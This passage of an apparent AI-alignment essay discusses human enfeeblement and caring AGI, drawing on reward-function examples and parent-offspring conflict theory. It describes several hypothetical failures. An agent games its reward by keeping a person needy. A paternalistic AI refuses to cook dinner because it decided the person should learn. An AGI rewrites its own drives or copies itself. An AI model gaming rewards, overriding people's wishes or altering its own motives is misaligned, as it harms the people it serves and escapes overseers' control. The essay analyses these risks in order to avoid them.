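Infants need others to do nearly everything for them, but adults treated the same way may lose abilities they value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger human enfeeblement. As machines take over more work, people could lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilization.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that people could lose the capacity to care about things. He divides this capacity into four skills: noticing what matters, putting a concern into words, committing to something without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. All four need practice, and an AI that drafts every difficult letter or always picks the best option takes away chances to practice them.

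Rousse says current AI systems mostly "cater", meaning that they satisfy immediate requests. Drawing on Alison Gopnik and Brian Christian, he contrasts this with good caregiving, which helps the other person become more independent and sometimes goes against their immediate wishes. His paper is a philosophical argument and presents no evidence that AI use has eroded these skills.

Some reward functions would make the problem worse. Suppose an agent earns reward each time it relieves a need, but loses nothing when the need grows. If a person's need rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the agent brings it back to 0.2, the agent gains 0.6. The agent could repeat this cycle, so it would earn more reward by keeping the person needy.

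The rule Yoshida and Man use avoids this problem. Their agents lose reward when a need rises and gain it when the need falls, so the same cycle gives −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. But the rule doesn't prevent a less obvious kind of dependence. An agent could keep someone fed, comfortable and entertained for decades, with every measured need close to zero, while the person forgot how to do anything alone.

The obvious remedy is to count a person's abilities and freedom of choice as part of their wellbeing. The agent would then have a reason to teach someone to cook as well as to serve them dinner. But this could become paternalism. The agent might refuse to make dinner because it has decided that the person ought to learn. Byrnes notes that sympathy alone also creates some motive to override people's wishes in order to make them feel better.

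*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply, which is to let people choose their own long-term goals and decide whether an AI should hold them to those goals. A student could ask an AI tutor to withhold answers until she has tried a problem herself, while someone who just wants a tax form completed could have the AI do it.

Consent doesn't solve everything, because a person who has grown dependent may sincerely choose to remain so. But lasting dependence isn't always a failure, since a disabled adult may want daily help for life and use it to live more freely. An AGI therefore shouldn't copy the fixed timetable of weaning. It could withdraw help when the person wants to do more alone, while still protecting them from serious danger.

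### Does the mother–infant relation fit at all?

Comparing a superintelligent AI to a mother captures its power over people, but the comparison fits less well over time. A child usually grows up to match its parents' abilities, whereas an AGI would more likely become even more capable relative to the people it looked after, and they would never outgrow their need for its goodwill. Lifelong care for an adult relative may be a closer comparison, but it is the kind of care researchers understand least at the neural level.

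In 1974, Robert Trivers explained why selection should make mothers and infants disagree about how much care the infant gets. Suppose another week of nursing raises one pup's chance of survival by B, but reduces the expected number of surviving siblings by C. The mother is equally related to all her young, so selection favors mothers who keep nursing only while B is greater than C. A pup shares on average half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favors pups that demand milk until B falls below C/2.

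If C is 0.2, for example, the mother should wean the pup once B drops below 0.2, while the pup should resist until B drops below 0.1. They are in conflict when B is between these two values. Hinton's observation that a baby can control its mother is only partly right, because selection has also favored mothers who resist some of their infants' demands.

A machine has no genes to pass on, so it needn't inherit this conflict. But a similar one arises whenever a carer has other things to do. An AGI might have to divide its help among billions of people and do other work too. People would then have a reason to exaggerate their needs, just as a pup can gain by begging harder than its hunger warrants. Byrnes points out that if someone cares about your feelings, you have an incentive to feel or fake whatever gets results.

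Natural selection shaped parental care only under the conditions that parents normally faced. Mouse mothers couldn't rewrite their own hypothalamus, copy themselves or make objects more appealing than a pup. An AGI might be able to do all three, so a drive that works well in mothers could fail the first time an AGI had those options.

Natural selection can also spread a drive to care that fails in one parent in a hundred, because the other 99 still raise young. If everyone depended on a single AGI whose drive to care had a 1% chance of failing, there would be a 1% chance of losing everyone.

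Designers do have one advantage. They can test a drive in many simulated worlds before relying on it, though it is hard to know which worlds to simulate. Balogh's 27 roles covered every situation in his original world, but his own extensions show that adding just a second thirsty person made them inadequate.
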